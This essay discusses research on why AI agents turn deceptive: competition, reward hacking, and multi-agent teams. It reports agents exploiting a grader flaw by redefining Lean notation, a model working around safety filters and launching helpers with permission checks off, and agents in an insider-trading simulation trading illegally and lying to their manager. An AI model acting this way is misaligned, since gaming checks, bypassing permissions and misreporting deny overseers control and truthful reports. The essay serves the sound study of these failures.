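Customers may also prefer agents that need less supervision. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act by themselves and adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop. If so, a firm that requires human approval for every purchase, for example, might lose business to a faster rival. Companies could then give agents more and more control because it is profitable, without any agent seeking it, so finding no power-seeking motive in the agents wouldn't rule out this risk.

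Competition can favour safer traits too. A company that lets an agent read its email has a strong reason to want one that resists prompt injection, so OpenAI has a commercial use for GPT-Red. Customers can also see when an assistant refuses a harmless request, so they may prefer a model that does this less, as OpenAI says Astra does. As with airlines, though, this pressure works only on faults that customers notice, and they usually don't notice when a convincing answer is false.

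### Human text and flawed rewards

Models can acquire the same traits without competition of either kind. To predict human text well, a network has to predict what a character in a thriller will say to hide a crime, or how a negotiator will exaggerate. It learns which lies sound plausible, and may produce them when a later prompt puts it in a similar position. OpenAI has decided to improve alignment partly by changing the mix of pretraining data, which suggests that it thinks this text affects how its models behave.

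Agents can also learn unwanted behaviour from faulty rewards, even when they aren't competing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments with four sizes of Qwen2.5, a small open language model. The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the models in simple environments with no rivals, where the visible reward was an imperfect substitute for what they wanted. In some environments they also kept a hidden score for safe behaviour. Because they had measured the same models before this training, they could confirm that the gap between the visible reward and the hidden score came from reinforcement learning and not from pretraining.

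A model that is trying hard to finish a task may also take more control than its user gave it. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission systems, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. Eagerness to finish the task is enough to explain this behaviour, though it looks somewhat like power-seeking.

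### A hundred agents that were supposed to cooperate

Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes a study in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work together to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with its own mathematical persona. They could use a public bulletin board, message one another and read a shared library, to which the system added every solution that passed the grader. They were instructed to collaborate and forbidden to cheat.

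The agents honestly solved 37 of the problems in about an hour. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck because of a fault in the grader and found a way around it. It then noticed a much bigger flaw. The grader blocked some commands but still allowed agents to redefine mathematical notation, so an agent could leave the text of a conjecture unchanged but alter what the symbols meant to make the statement trivially true.

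Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through the shared library and no problems remained. In all, 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter audited others' work, boycotted the cheating or complained about it.

Cooperation helped the cheating spread, because the library turned one agent's discovery into an example for everyone. There may have been some rivalry too, since the instructions threatened individual submissions with "zero credit" and the agents had a limited number of problems to solve. But DeepMind hadn't set the agents against each other, and their parameters didn't change during the study, so whatever made them willing to cheat was already in the model, the instructions or the situation.

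A single fixed drive also does not easily explain the result, because the agents that cheated and those that complained had identical parameters. The difference in their behavior must have come from their personas, what they had read, the problems they faced or chance.

### More deception in teams

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compared single agents with teams. In the simulation, an AI system manages a company's investments and receives a secret tip about a coming merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal insider trading. The system decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager and then answers a direct question about what it knew. It receives no prompt to use or hide the tip.

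In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others three agents divided it. One gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the decision and wrote the report. The researchers tested seven open models with four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, running each combination 100 times. Another language model judged the results.

| | One agent | Team of three |
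|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a deceptive report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, among those that gave a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Each figure in the last row is the product of the three above it. If teams had made the illegal trade as rarely as single agents but kept their own rates for the other two steps, only 32.3% of runs would have ended in lasting deception. Almost all of the increase therefore came from teams making the trade more often. Single agents and teams that made the trade nearly always lied about it.

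Part of the effect may come from how the researchers divided the work. The information agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private signals, so the others received the tip as part of a colleague's normal work. Having one agent perform the same three roles in turn would be a useful comparison. How the agents communicated seems to matter less. With one model under strong pressure, lasting deception occurred in 85% of runs when agents passed work from one to the next and in 78% when they discussed it freely.

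Onyame and colleagues gave the models more honesty training, using general examples of honest behaviour that didn't involve insider trading, and lasting deception among teams fell from 62% to 30%. It fell to 15% after a further stage in which a smaller honest model guided each model's own answers. This suggests that later training can weaken a habit of deception even in a situation the training didn't cover, though the researchers didn't test a habit that a model had learned by competing.

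Groups of agents have also committed serious misconduct outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Could rivalry still make it worse?

Agents can become deceptive without rivals. Even if a developer removed every contest from training, human text, faulty rewards and the effects of teamwork could still lead to deception. But these other causes don't show that competition is harmless. Rivalry could add to the deception, or reduce it by giving agents a reason to expose one another.

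The insider-trading simulation could help answer this if researchers added a second team and told both that the manager would keep only the more profitable one. In a separate version, the manager would judge each team against a fixed target that was equally hard to reach. If the rival teams lied more, competition would have increased lying beyond what ordinary pressure to perform produces. The researchers should start with mild pressure, because when the organisation faced an existential threat, teams without a rival already made the illegal trade in 95.6% of runs, leaving little room for an increase. Finding out whether training on such contests changes the models themselves would still require the direct test described earlier.
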